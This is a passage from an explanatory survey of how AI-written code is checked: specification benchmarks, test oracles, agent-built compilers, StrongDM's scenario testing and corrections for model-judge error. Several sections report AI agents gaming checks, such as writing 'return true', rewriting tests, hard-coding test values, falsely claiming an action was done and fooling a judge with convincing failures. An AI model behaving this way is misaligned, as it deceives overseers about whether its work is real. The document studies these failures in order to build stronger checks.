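The tool can also show that a specification is strong, in the sense that it allows only one output for each input. It uses Dafny to prove that any two outputs satisfying the postcondition for the same input must be equal.

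The results cast doubt on labels from both people and models. In one benchmark labelled by human annotators, 19 of the 185 specifications labelled strong were weak. In another, the benchmark's makers labelled a specification strong if they had asked a model to write a strong one. In that benchmark's single-function files, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70%) were weak.

A specification that is weak in this sense can still be strong enough, since some tasks have several right answers. A strong specification can also be wrong. Silva and colleagues found one that allowed exactly one output for each input but described the wrong behaviour for the task. The human annotators had called it weak, which was correct for the purposes of the task.

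### How well agents write specifications

Agarwal and colleagues used the four kinds of test case to build a benchmark, Verus-SpecBench. Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest site. An agent reads the problem statement and writes a precondition and a postcondition. It can try its draft on three sample cases, all of which a correct specification accepts. It has 75 minutes and $2.50 for each task, and it succeeds only if the specification classifies every case correctly. Each task has about 230 cases on average, most of them hidden from the agent.

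Some cases come from Codeforces' official tests, which supply valid inputs and right outputs. The others come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break a rival's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, it becomes an invalid-input case. If the input is valid, Codeforces judges the rival program's output, and the input and output together become a right-output or wrong-output case.

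| Model | Right on every case | Right on every case it should accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 21.5% | 24.8% |

The difference between the two columns is the share of specifications that accept everything they should but also something they should not. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote such specifications for 19% of all tasks. Ordinary tests would have missed all of them, because those tests contain only valid inputs and correct outputs. The open models' scores partly reflect trouble with the language, since many of their specifications did not compile.

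In one task, a program must divide a range of numbers into pairs whose members share no factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted 3 and 6. On another task, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected correct answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler one.

Misunderstanding the problem isn't the main cause of these failures. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and every input had just one right output. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them (82%). It was also inconsistent over three attempts, getting 75.6% of the specifications right at least once but only 34.8% right every time.

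The scores date from May 2026, and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on this benchmark. Inferring them from progress in coding would be risky, because *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) reports that newer models' gains on coding benchmarks did not reliably carry over to specifications. The two models that wrote the best specifications in that comparison, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5, also scored highest on the mathematics competition AIME. If writing specifications depends mainly on mathematical ability, current models should do considerably better than those in the table, but two models are weak evidence that it does.

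Asking a model to review the specification takes less effort than collecting test cases, but it catches fewer faults. GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, given the problem statement and a few official tests. Of the specifications that compiled, 191 had failed test cases, and the model called 49 of those correct (26%). It also rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every case. A different model might have judged better, since this one was reviewing specifications that contained its own misunderstandings.

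The test cases also miss some faults. To find out which faults each kind of test case catches, Wang and colleagues took specifications that were equivalent to a reference, made one small change to each, and ran the VerusEval test cases on the 943 altered specifications. Correct input-output pairs exposed 391 of the 394 preconditions that had become too strong. Invalid inputs exposed 46 of the 62 that had become too weak, and wrong outputs exposed 334 of the 415 weakened postconditions. No test case exposed any of the 72 postconditions that had become stronger.

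The changed postconditions passed because all the correct outputs came from one reference program, and the postconditions still fitted what that program did. If a task allows results in any order and the reference program happens to sort them, a postcondition that requires sorted results will pass. Correct outputs from several different programs would help. The Codeforces hacks provide some, because the site accepts any valid answer from a competitor's program.

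Each invalid test input should break only one condition of the precondition. When Wang and colleagues deleted the condition *N* > 0 from one precondition, no test detected the change, because every invalid input in the set also broke some other condition.

### Who decides what the right answer is

All these tests need a person or program to determine which inputs are valid and which outputs are right. Agarwal and colleagues could rely on Codeforces, which has software that checks the inputs and judges the outputs of every contest problem. That software is itself a kind of specification, so the benchmark tests new specifications against older ones. Most software projects have no older specification to test against.

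The older specification can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and on review 36 of these appeared to have defects. One, for a function that returns the smallest number in a list, did not require the result to be in the list. All 11 verified specifications that models had written for this function did require it, so they seemed not to match the reference. After Wang and colleagues corrected the reference, 10 of the 11 were equivalent to it.

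Checking the reference would require another reference, which would itself need checking. Lahiri argues that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, because the intention exists only in the user's head. The chain of checks therefore has to end with a person's judgment, and test cases at least let that person judge concrete inputs and outputs instead of logical formulas.

A specification that matched the program's bugs would pass if the right outputs came from the agent's own program, even though getting them that way would avoid asking anyone. Models make the same mistake when they write a specification while looking at the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) has a separate category for specifications "misled by the implementation".

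There are better ways to reduce the user's work. Altering the output of one approved example can produce many wrong-output cases, without more work from the user when only one output is right. Existing tests for an older version of the software can supply more cases. DafnyCert's second program comes with an input on which two programs disagree, so the user only has to say which output, if either, is right. The number of cases needed may also be manageable. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated how often smaller sets of cases would have exposed the faulty specifications, most of the benefit came from the first few dozen of each kind, though that is still more than most users would want to write by hand.

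Other methods try to do without the user by having a model write many specifications and looking for agreement. The simplest is to take a vote, which fails when the model keeps making the same mistake. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash for 30 specifications of a function that returns the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Eight wrongly allowed −1 for any list and only five were correct, so the faulty version won the vote.

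Their own method is designed to make repeated mistakes less likely. For each task, it builds two small formal languages from fragments of the model's draft specifications, chosen so that the same draft has a different structure in each. The model then writes the specification in both languages. The method accepts the result only if a solver, a program that decides questions of logic, proves the two versions equivalent. Averaged over tasks and three model settings, the share of accepted specifications that passed every test was 22 percentage points higher than with voting.

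This improvement comes largely from leaving more tasks without an accepted specification. The method accepted a specification for only 30% of the tasks on the easier benchmark and 9% on the harder one, compared with 73% and 49% for voting. Two wrong specifications were also still equivalent fairly often. On the easier benchmark, this happened in 25% of cases when the model wrote both in the usual language, and in 22% when it wrote them in the two special languages.

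Another approach is to have a model translate the formal specification back into plain language. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) then uses models to check whether each clause in the translation matches one in the original text, and whether each clause in the original matches one in the translation. This can catch a clause that was lost or changed in translation, but not one that the user never wrote down. Dai and colleagues tested a related method, which translates the specification into plain language and back into logic, and accepts it if the two formal versions are equivalent. The method accepted specifications for 65% of the easier tasks, although the model had produced a correct candidate for only 39% of them.

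Disagreement between specifications can be more informative than agreement. One of Dai and colleagues' tasks is to check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the description doesn't specify the answer when the word to be found is empty. Eight of ten specifications in the first of the two special languages required False for an empty word, while all ten in the second required True. A vote among ordinary specifications would have settled on True, which is the benchmark's expected answer, and nobody would have noticed that the description left the choice open. Whether an empty order number is valid in the online shop is the same kind of question, and someone who knows what the shop needs has to answer it.

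## Choosing how each output will be judged

Suppose three people share a restaurant bill of 10,000 cents, and an agent has written the function that splits it. A machine can quickly run the function on a million different bills, but it also needs a way to tell whether each set of shares is right. This is the oracle problem, in which the right answers are often hard to find even though inputs are easy to generate. In 1982 the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if determining its correct output is impossible or takes impractical effort. Many useful programs come close to that description, since people write them to get answers they don't already have.

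*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, noted that researchers had spent nearly four decades studying how to generate test inputs but had paid far less attention to judging the outputs. When there was no other oracle, a person had to check every result.

A team should prefer an oracle that determines the whole output, because a wrong program is least likely to pass it. If none exists, the team can still check each output against rules that any correct output must obey.

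### Known answers and trusted programs

The simplest oracle is an answer that somebody has worked out beforehand. For the bill, a test can require the shares 3,334, 3,333 and 3,333. This test catches any wrong result for 10,000 cents but doesn't check other amounts. It can also be a false oracle, a check that rejects behaviour the specification allows. If nobody specified who pays the extra cent, 3,333, 3,334 and 3,333 is also right, and the test should ignore the order of the shares.

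A trusted program can supply an answer for every input. In differential testing, a machine runs the new program and the trusted one on the same inputs and reports any difference. The trusted program may be an older version, a competitor's product or a slow program that is easy to get right. For the bill, the slow program could hand out the cents one at a time, going round the table until none are left. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* recommends that the user and the AI write a simple, inefficient program together, and that the AI then write a fast one that must match it.

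The best-known demonstration of checking programs by comparing their outputs used C compilers. Csmith, a tool from the University of Utah, generates random C programs but not their expected output, so a wrong translation shows up only when compilers disagree. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs after three years of using Csmith. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

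A difference counts as a bug only if the input is valid. The C standard allows any result for certain mistakes in a program, such as reading beyond the end of an array, and calls this undefined behaviour. If a program contains such a mistake, two correct compilers may produce versions of it that behave differently. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes a similar problem in testing XLA, a compiler for machine-learning programs. The engineers' early comparisons produced far more false alarms than real bugs, partly because the random inputs included negative numbers for an operation that takes a square root. They consider even a 5% false-alarm rate fatal, because engineers who have wasted hours on one false alarm stop paying attention to the next.

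Differential testing also misses any error that both programs share. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) gives the example of comparing two modes of one compiler. If the bug is in a part that both modes use, they produce the same wrong output.

### An agent-built compiler with GCC as the reference

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of Rust. Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment, because an agent will solve the wrong problem if the tests don't check for the right one.

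At first each agent picked a different failing test from existing compiler test suites, and later a different small open-source project to compile. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel. Compiling it is a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved this with GCC, a long-established C compiler. A test harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the new compiler were not the problem. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC and tried again, which narrowed down the faulty ones. This let each agent work on a different bug. The method missed pairs of files that worked separately but failed together, so the agents needed a further search to find them.

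The finished compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors and passed 99% of the tests in most test suites. It still relied on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn compiled code into a runnable file, were buggy. The code it produced was less efficient than what GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. By the end, new features and fixes often broke something that had worked.

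Randomly generated programs revealed errors that the test suites had missed. Regehr (2026), whose group created the program generator Csmith, cites early results in which the compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs. It also mistranslated 5 of 101 programs from YARPGen, a later generator from the same group. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print, so it needs no second compiler. One failing program, reduced to a few lines, does little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3 and print the result.

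Regehr then ran YARPGen in a loop. He shrank each program that failed and gave it to OpenAI's agent Codex so that it could fix the compiler, with the established compilers GCC and LLVM as references. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen programs run overnight exposed no further errors, and neither did about 200,000 from Csmith. Codex once wrongly tried to fix the compiler's handling of a program that contained undefined behaviour, but Regehr noticed and discarded the change. He does not know whether the fixes are good beyond seeming to work, and he does not want to study the code to find out.

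*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* had predicted that this compiler would not generalise, because it contained values hard-coded to satisfy the tests. Regehr had also thought it possible that the design suited only its original tests, but 11 repairs were enough for the part of C that the two generators cover. He expects more bugs outside that part. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) recall that other methods found many more bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith seemed to have run out of them. A generator can stop finding bugs because it never produces the kind of program that would trigger those that remain.

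The choice of programs matters for the same reason. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes another agent-built C compiler, which initially mistranslated six of 100 Csmith programs. All six passed after repairs, but the test used the same 100 programs each time, so it is much weaker evidence than Regehr's tests on fresh programs. Seven of the 100 timed out under both compilers, so their outputs could not be compared.

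Comparing more than the final output makes the evidence stronger. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel agents spent six weeks porting the verified compiler CompCert (Leroy, 2009) to the language Lean. The tests compared both compilers' internal versions of each program after each of nine stages, and these were byte-for-byte identical on 18,807 programs. Comparing only what the compiled programs printed could have missed a wrongly ported optimisation that happened not to change the printed output.

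### Comparisons that miss the fault

A team can have a good reference and still fail to use it. Hassnain (2026), in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, surveyed 34 systems that use language models to translate C programs into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors. Each system's reported success rate is based on its own check. For the eleven systems with published C and Rust that others could run, Hassnain ran both versions on generated inputs and compared every output.

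All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check, as released, never compared the programs on an input that would have exposed the fault. In three others, it used such an input but compared only part of the output.

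One function should have computed *n*(2*n* − 1), which is 15 for *n* = 3, but its Rust translation computed *n*², which is 9, and still passed two checks. The first check ran the translation on 12 and the reference on 0 or 1, and could never reach the line that compares the results. The second, as released, only replayed saved inputs, and only 2 of the 506 programs in the collection came with any.

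A different system tested its translated compression program on a million random inputs, all at least ten characters long, so the tests never included an empty input. Given one, the translation wrote nothing, while the original C program wrote a valid empty archive. In another case, the check for a translated version of the compression program bzip2 passed the output through a recovery tool before comparing it. Every file the translation produced began with 5,000 zero bytes, and ordinary bzip2 rejects such files.

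To avoid attributing undefined behaviour in the C program to the translation, Hassnain counted a difference only if the C program passed two tools that detect such behaviour, under both GCC and Clang, and gave the same result at three levels of optimisation. A reference program can still be wrong. In one of the 160 defects, the Rust was correct and the C was wrong, but the difference counted as a defect because the C was the oracle.

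Anyone using a reference can avoid most of these failures by comparing every output, using inputs the builder has not seen, and confirming that the check runs its comparison. A quick way to confirm this is to give the check a program known to be wrong, but only one of the 34 systems had its check tested this way.

### Rules for answers nobody knows

Most new software has no trusted predecessor to compare its output with. If one of the program's operations undoes another, as decompressing a file undoes compressing it, an easy check is to run both and see whether the result matches the original. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, found a bug with this kind of round trip in a library for Amazon's cloud. A function was supposed to split a dictionary, which is a table of names and values, into pieces that together make up the original, but it returned the first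 piece repeatedly.

A round-trip check misses errors that cancel out. An agent converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for inputs under a gigabyte. But a compressor and decompressor that both leave the data unchanged would also have this property. The converted library also passed zlib's existing tests, which makes such a trivial solution very unlikely.

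For the bill, the round-trip check adds the shares and compares the sum with the total. This accepts shares of 3,334, 3,333 and 3,333 cents, but it also accepts 10,000, 0 and 0. The specification therefore also needs a rule that no two shares differ by more than one cent.

These rules are properties, and property-based testing checks them on many generated inputs. Besides the rules, a team needs a generator that produces valid bills. Libraries such as Hypothesis, for Python, run the test and shrink any failing input to a simpler one. If a program rounds every share down and loses the remainder, Hypothesis might first find the error on a bill of 48,271 cents split among 17 people, then reduce the example to one cent split between two.

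The two rules determine the shares completely, apart from who pays the odd cents. A third rule compares two runs of the program: if the bill grows by one cent, exactly one person's share changes, and it changes by one cent. Testing with rules of this kind is called metamorphic testing. It works even when nobody knows the right answer for either run, as long as the relation between the answers is known. For example, sin(π − *x*) must equal sin(*x*), so a tester can check a sine function against this rule without knowing the correct value of either.

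Each of the following faulty programs breaks at least one rule:

| Program | Shares of 10,000 | Shares of 10,001 | Shares add up to the total | Shares differ by at most one cent | One more cent changes one share by one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the first person everything | 10,000, 0, 0 | 10,001, 0, 0 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Loses one cent before splitting | 3,333, 3,333, 3,333 | 3,334, 3,333, 3,333 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
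| Moves the odd cents around | 3,334, 3,333, 3,333 | 3,333, 3,334, 3,334 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Rounds every share down | 3,333, 3,333, 3,333 | 3,333, 3,333, 3,333 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Gives odd cents to the first people in order | 3,334, 3,333, 3,333 | 3,334, 3,334, 3,333 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The first three programs each fail only one rule, so dropping any rule would let a faulty program through. The third rule may be too strong. If the diners want to draw lots for the odd cent, a program that assigns it at random is correct, and the rule would wrongly reject it. The last program passes every rule, but it always charges the same person the extra cent, which may annoy someone who eats with the same friends every week.

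Metamorphic rules are particularly useful for programs with no single right output. A server that runs a language model may have many acceptable answers to a question, but under fixed settings it should give the same one whether or not it is handling other people's questions at the time. Such a rule won't catch a bug that affects both runs equally, just as the rule about the extra cent won't catch a program that charges one person everything.

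### Sequences of actions

Splitting the bill is a single calculation, but an app that collects the money also has to record what each person has paid. Suppose Ann pays her 3,334 cents, and then somebody orders a coffee for 300. The new total is 10,300 cents, which the function correctly splits into 3,434, 3,433 and 3,433. If the app has already marked Ann as finished, the restaurant loses 100 cents. If it charges her the full 3,434, she overpays by 3,334. Tests of the splitting function alone cannot find either bug, because every call to it returned the right result.

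In model-based testing, someone writes a small model of the states an app may be in and the actions that may follow. For an app that splits a bill, the model needs only the total, the people and what each has paid. A program generates random sequences of orders, payments and refunds, applies them to both the app and the model, and checks after every step that the two agree on what each person still owes. It also tries actions that the model forbids and checks that the app rejects them. Sion and April's examples of forbidden actions are paying twice and refunding a payment that the system never collected.

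The model is a trusted program that remembers earlier actions. Like any other reference, it can share the builder's mistaken assumptions. If the model's author and the builder both assumed that nobody orders anything after paying, no test will include a coffee ordered after payment. A model that takes one action at a time also cannot represent two people paying at once, so simultaneous events need explicit treatment.

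### Results that come with evidence

For some problems, the program can return evidence that its answer is right. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn calls this evidence a certificate, which a simple checker should be able to verify and which should convince even a non-expert user. Earlier, in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, Blum and Kannan (1995) developed the related idea of checking each result a program gives, whether or not the program is correct in general.

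The bill is almost too simple an example of this, because the checker would avoid only an easy division. The function could return 3,333 and 1 along with the shares, and the checker would confirm that 3 × 3,333 + 1 = 10,000 and that one person pays a cent more than the others.

Certificates are more useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Mehlhorn's example from graph theory can be restated as a dinner party. A host wants to know whether the guests can sit at two tables so that nobody shares a table with an enemy. If they can, the program returns a seating plan, and the checker checks that each pair of enemies is split up. If they can't, the program returns a ring of an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, but because their number is odd, the first and last, who are also enemies, would end up at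 the same table. Either way, the checker needs only a few lines of code, even if the program that found the answer is complicated.

Certificates suit unread code well because people need to read only the checker. The checker can also run on every answer the program gives after release, so it covers the inputs that users actually enter. But the builder has to make the program produce certificates, and many requirements have no suitable kind of certificate. For example, a certificate can show that a seating plan keeps enemies apart, but not that the host entered the right list of enemies.

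### Agents as authors of properties

Tools for property-based testing have existed since 2000, but programmers use them less than ordinary tests because good properties are hard to think of. Maaz and colleagues gave this work to an agent running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read a Python module's code and documentation, used them to propose properties the module should have, and tested those properties with Hypothesis. It then examined each failure and either corrected its test or wrote a bug report.

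The agent examined 933 modules from 100 packages and wrote 984 reports, at a cost of about $5,500. Maaz and colleagues reviewed 50 of the reports and judged that 56% described real bugs and 32% were worth sending to the maintainers. The cost was $5.56 per report and about $10 per real bug, though the true cost per bug may be higher because they drew the 50 from reports that a model had rated in the top 80%. Of the 21 reports with the highest rating, 18 described real bugs. One bug was in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical work, where rounding errors sometimes caused a function to return a negative number when it never should.

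Some false alarms arose because the agent relied on names. It expected a class called LookupDict to behave like a dictionary, but its maintainers had never meant it to. It also reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. Its maintainers replied that this was intended, because calendars differ, but admitted that it was confusing. When the code is the only evidence of intent, an agent has to guess. Two human reviewers of the reports did not agree very often at first either.

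*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including compilers, databases and the remote-login program OpenSSH. With Claude Opus 5, writing the tests cost about $2.20 per feature. Only nine of the 30 failures sampled were real bugs.

For a separate bug hunt across 742 features, Naziri and colleagues added two filters. An agent discarded the failures it considered false, and the researchers read the remaining candidates before reporting any. They filed 180 reports. Maintainers had confirmed 109, rejected three and not yet answered the other 68. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs, so 65 were new. So few rejections suggest that the filters removed most false alarms, but nobody reviewed the failures the agent discarded, which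 may have included real bugs.

One confirmed bug was in cronie, a program that runs jobs at set times. The agent wrote a 92-line model of the rules in cronie's manual and compared it with the times that cronie listed. A job set for every second day of the week, starting on Sunday, should not run on Monday, but cronie listed a run at midnight on Monday. In the agent's tests, 78% of the properties were stated in documentation, so a good manual is useful for testing even if no person reads it.

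Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes or hangs. Fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs, usually detects only these failures. Testers therefore don't have to specify the correct output, but fuzzing misses bugs that only make the output wrong. Over 12 hours on GCC and Clang, the fuzzer MetaMut found 23 distinct crashes and the agent's tests found four, with none in common. MetaMut also reached more of the compilers' code. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two, with the fuzzer supplying inputs and the agent supplying properties.

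An oracle can judge only behavior that it can observe. Cronie, for example, does not show whether it has read a line of its configuration file as a setting or as a job. To find out, the agent added the line to a file that already had 1,000 settings, the most that cronie allows. An error message meant that cronie had read the line as a setting. Builders could avoid such tricks by having programs record their internal decisions, but Naziri and colleagues did not test this.

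Symbolic execution is another way to search for inputs that break a property. It follows the paths through the code and uses a solver to work out which inputs would break the property, rather than trying particular values. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, had agents write contracts for 5,406 functions in 11 Python web applications, along with a simplified model of each application's database. The search tool reported violations in 39% of the functions it ran on. Most of these reports were false alarms caused by the simplified database models.

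Another agent removed the false alarms, and tests on the real applications reproduced the remaining 1,050 bugs. The search tool had found 221 of them, and the agents had noticed the other 829 while writing the contracts. A model that only inspected the code found 1,824 bugs but missed 312 of the 1,050. The search tool was best at finding crashes on unusual inputs such as empty strings, while inspection mostly found wrong outputs. Granberry and colleagues warn that a clean result may only mean that the agent's postcondition was too weak.

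### Which oracle for which requirement

Most programs need several oracles because they have different kinds of requirements. The table lists the best oracle for each kind. The last row covers requirements that no exact rule can capture. For these, a team can use a model judge, which is a language model that classifies observed behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable.

| Kind of requirement | Oracle | In the restaurant | What it can miss |
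|---|---|---|---|
| An exact result for a particular case | Known answer | 10,000 cents gives 3,334, 3,333 and 3,333 in some order | Errors on every other input |
| The same behaviour as an older or simpler program | Differential testing | The shares match those from handing out cents one at a time | Errors that both programs share |
| Information that must survive a conversion | Round trip | The shares add up to the total | Errors that cancel out |
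| A rule that every result must obey | Property-based testing | No two shares differ by more than one cent | Anything the rules leave out |
| A known relation between results | Metamorphic testing | One more cent changes one share by one cent | Errors that affect both runs equally |
| Behaviour that depends on earlier events | Model-based testing | Nobody pays twice, even after a late order | Events that the model leaves out |
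| An answer that is hard to find and easy to check | Certificate | A seating plan, or a ring of enemies that rules one out | A wrong description of the problem |
| No crashes or hangs | Fuzzing | The app survives a bill for zero people | Wrong answers |
| A quality that no exact rule captures | Person or model judge | The app explains the odd cent clearly | Whatever the judge overlooks |

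## Judging whole-system behaviour with scenarios and model judges

An app can explain in many acceptable ways why one diner pays an extra cent, and no exact rule covers them all. The problem grows when the software contains a language model. Suppose an assistant handles requests for access to a company's files. A new employee asks for the sales folder, and the assistant checks with her manager, gives her access and tells her so. Each time it handles such a request, it may word its messages differently, ask more or fewer questions, or take some steps in a different order. A test that accepts only one exact sequence would reject most of the good runs.

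A team can write a scenario, an end-to-end account of what a user does and needs. A model judge then reads the record of each run and decides whether the user got what she needed. The main public account of this method comes from StrongDM, a security company whose AI team does not read the code its agents write.

### StrongDM's software factory

In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) describes founding the team with Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan on 14 July 2025, when he was StrongDM's chief technology officer. Earlier models had accumulated errors on long coding tasks until the program collapsed. He noticed that with the October 2024 revision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, long runs began to make programs more correct instead. The team wrote a charter in its first hour, and he now considers "Hands off!" its most important line. At the time it was only a hunch about how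 far they could get without writing code by hand. In his account, published in February 2026, he turns it into two rules: humans must not write code or review it.

The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents took shortcuts. They wrote `return true`, which passes a narrow test without doing the work. For instance, a function that decides whether someone may open a file could always return true and pass if the tests covered only people with permission. Larger tests did not solve the problem, because an agent that can edit the codebase can also rewrite a test to match its code.

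The team therefore wrote scenarios and often stored them outside the codebase. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, traces the idea to Cem Kaner's 2003 work on scenario testing and compares it to hiring an outside team of testers. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, work starts from a "seed", which may be a specification, a few sentences or a screenshot. The agents then build, run and correct the software until the held-out scenarios pass and keep passing.

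The software managed permissions across several online services, so the scenarios needed those services too. Live services limit requests, charge for some, and may treat heavy testing as an attack. The team therefore had agents build working copies of the login service Okta, the task tracker Jira, the chat service Slack, and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. The team calls these copies the Digital Twin Universe. With them, it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and provoke failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

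Willison visited in October 2025, three months after the team formed, and saw working copies of half a dozen services. In the copy of Slack, simulated employees introduced themselves and then asked for access to other systems. Willison was struck that anyone would build security software this way. McCarthy writes that a factory has room for improvement if it has not spent $1,000 per engineer that day on tokens, the units AI companies charge by. Willison puts this at $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method far less interesting at that price.

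### What became of it

The security company Delinea completed its purchase of StrongDM on 5 March 2026 (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). In a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, copied by frontpage, Willison said he had heard that the sale concerned the core business and had nothing to do with the AI team. He also pointed out that the factory was the research lab's method and not yet the way StrongDM built its main product.

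At least one of the lab's products seems to have gone further and become part of a commercial security platform. StrongDM's *Factory*, an overview of the project, lists an identity system called StrongDM ID among the things the AI team built. In March 2026 Yubico (2026), which makes security keys, announced an integration with Delinea's platform that uses StrongDM ID. If the team followed its own rules, no person had read the code for StrongDM ID.

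McCarthy has since left. A conference biography on Sched describes him as founder and chief executive of Diffusion, working on software factories for "high-consequence settings". The idea has also spread to other companies. In September 2026 an engineering leader at Imprint was working out how to adopt it, and in *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026) tentatively traced the AI sense of "software factory" to McCarthy's post.

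Published evidence for StrongDM's factory lags behind the claims made for it. The company's overview lists principles, techniques, products and a report on which models the team uses, and its summary describes the factory as "what happens when validation replaces code review", but neither gives any results. A critic in Hacker News' *Building Attractor* complained that the site had no defect rates, cost comparisons or production outcomes, and nothing published since appears to answer the complaint.

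Outsiders could at least inspect CXDB, a database for agents' conversation histories, which the team released with about 32,000 lines of code. One reader spent a few minutes on it and found code that silently ignored errors, and code that decided what to do next by searching for words in its own error messages. The reader was not sure that any of it was a bug. A team member replied that he would have agents work on the problems, and that human experts could still generally beat the models. This review does not show how often the software failed its users, which the scenarios were meant to measure.

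### What the satisfaction score estimates

StrongDM uses a measure it calls "satisfaction", which is the fraction of observed runs, across all scenarios, that probably satisfy the user. If the team runs 100 scenarios ten times each and the judge accepts 900 of the 1,000 runs, satisfaction is 90%.

A score of 90% may mean that every scenario fails one time in ten, or that a tenth of the scenarios always fail and the rest never do. In the first case the software is erratic, and in the second it lacks something specific, such as a way to withdraw access when an employee leaves. The team should therefore look at the score for each scenario as well as the total.

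Satisfaction is also an average over scenarios the team chose, and users' real requests can differ from them. If withdrawing access makes up 1% of the scenarios, a complete failure there lowers the score by only one percentage point, even if it affects 10% of real requests. Running the scenarios more times makes the estimate for them more precise but does not cover any that are missing. The score will also be too high if the team keeps changing the software until the same scenarios pass, because those scenarios gradually stop representing situations the builder has not dealt with.

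Some requirements should not be averaged into a score. An assistant that grants access to a confidential folder without the manager's approval once in a thousand runs could still score 99.9%. A program can check that rule exactly by reading the simulated services' records and confirming that an approval came before every grant of access. The judge then only has to assess matters such as whether the assistant explained a refusal clearly. It should see those records as well as the assistant's messages, since an assistant can say it has removed someone's access when it has not.

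### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even with ideal scenarios, the score is only the share of runs that the judge accepts. Let *p* be the true share of good runs, *g* the share of good runs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of bad runs that it accepts. The observed score *q* is then

q = g·p + b·(1 − p)

and solving for *p* gives

p = (q − b) / (g − b)

Suppose the judge accepts 95% of good runs and 10% of bad ones, and the observed score is 90%. The true rate of good runs is (0.90 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or about 94%. The observed score is too low here because good runs are so common that the judge wrongly rejects more runs than it wrongly accepts.

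Now suppose the builder has learned what the judge tends to accept. Its failures look more convincing, with confident messages and tidy records, and the judge accepts half of them. The same 90% pass rate then implies a true success rate of (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50), or about 89%.

| Out of 1,000 runs | Judge accepts 10% of bad runs | Judge accepts 50% of bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Good and accepted | 894 | 844 |
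| Bad and accepted | 6 | 56 |
| Good and rejected | 47 | 44 |
| Bad and rejected | 53 | 56 |
| Observed score | 90% | 90% |
| True rate | 94% | 89% |

The number of bad runs has almost doubled, but the score has not changed. A team that investigates only rejected runs would hardly notice, since about half of them are bad in either case. But if people read 100 randomly chosen accepted runs, they should find about one bad run in the first case and six in the second.

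Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires knowing *g* and *b*, and *g* matters more when most runs are good. If people label 100 good runs and the judge accepts 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for *g* runs from about 89% to 98%. With *b* fixed at 10%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere between 91% and 100%. If the correction gives an impossible result, at least one of the assumed error rates must be wrong or the sample too small. For example, an observed score of 97% would give a true rate of 102%.

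### How far model judges can be trusted

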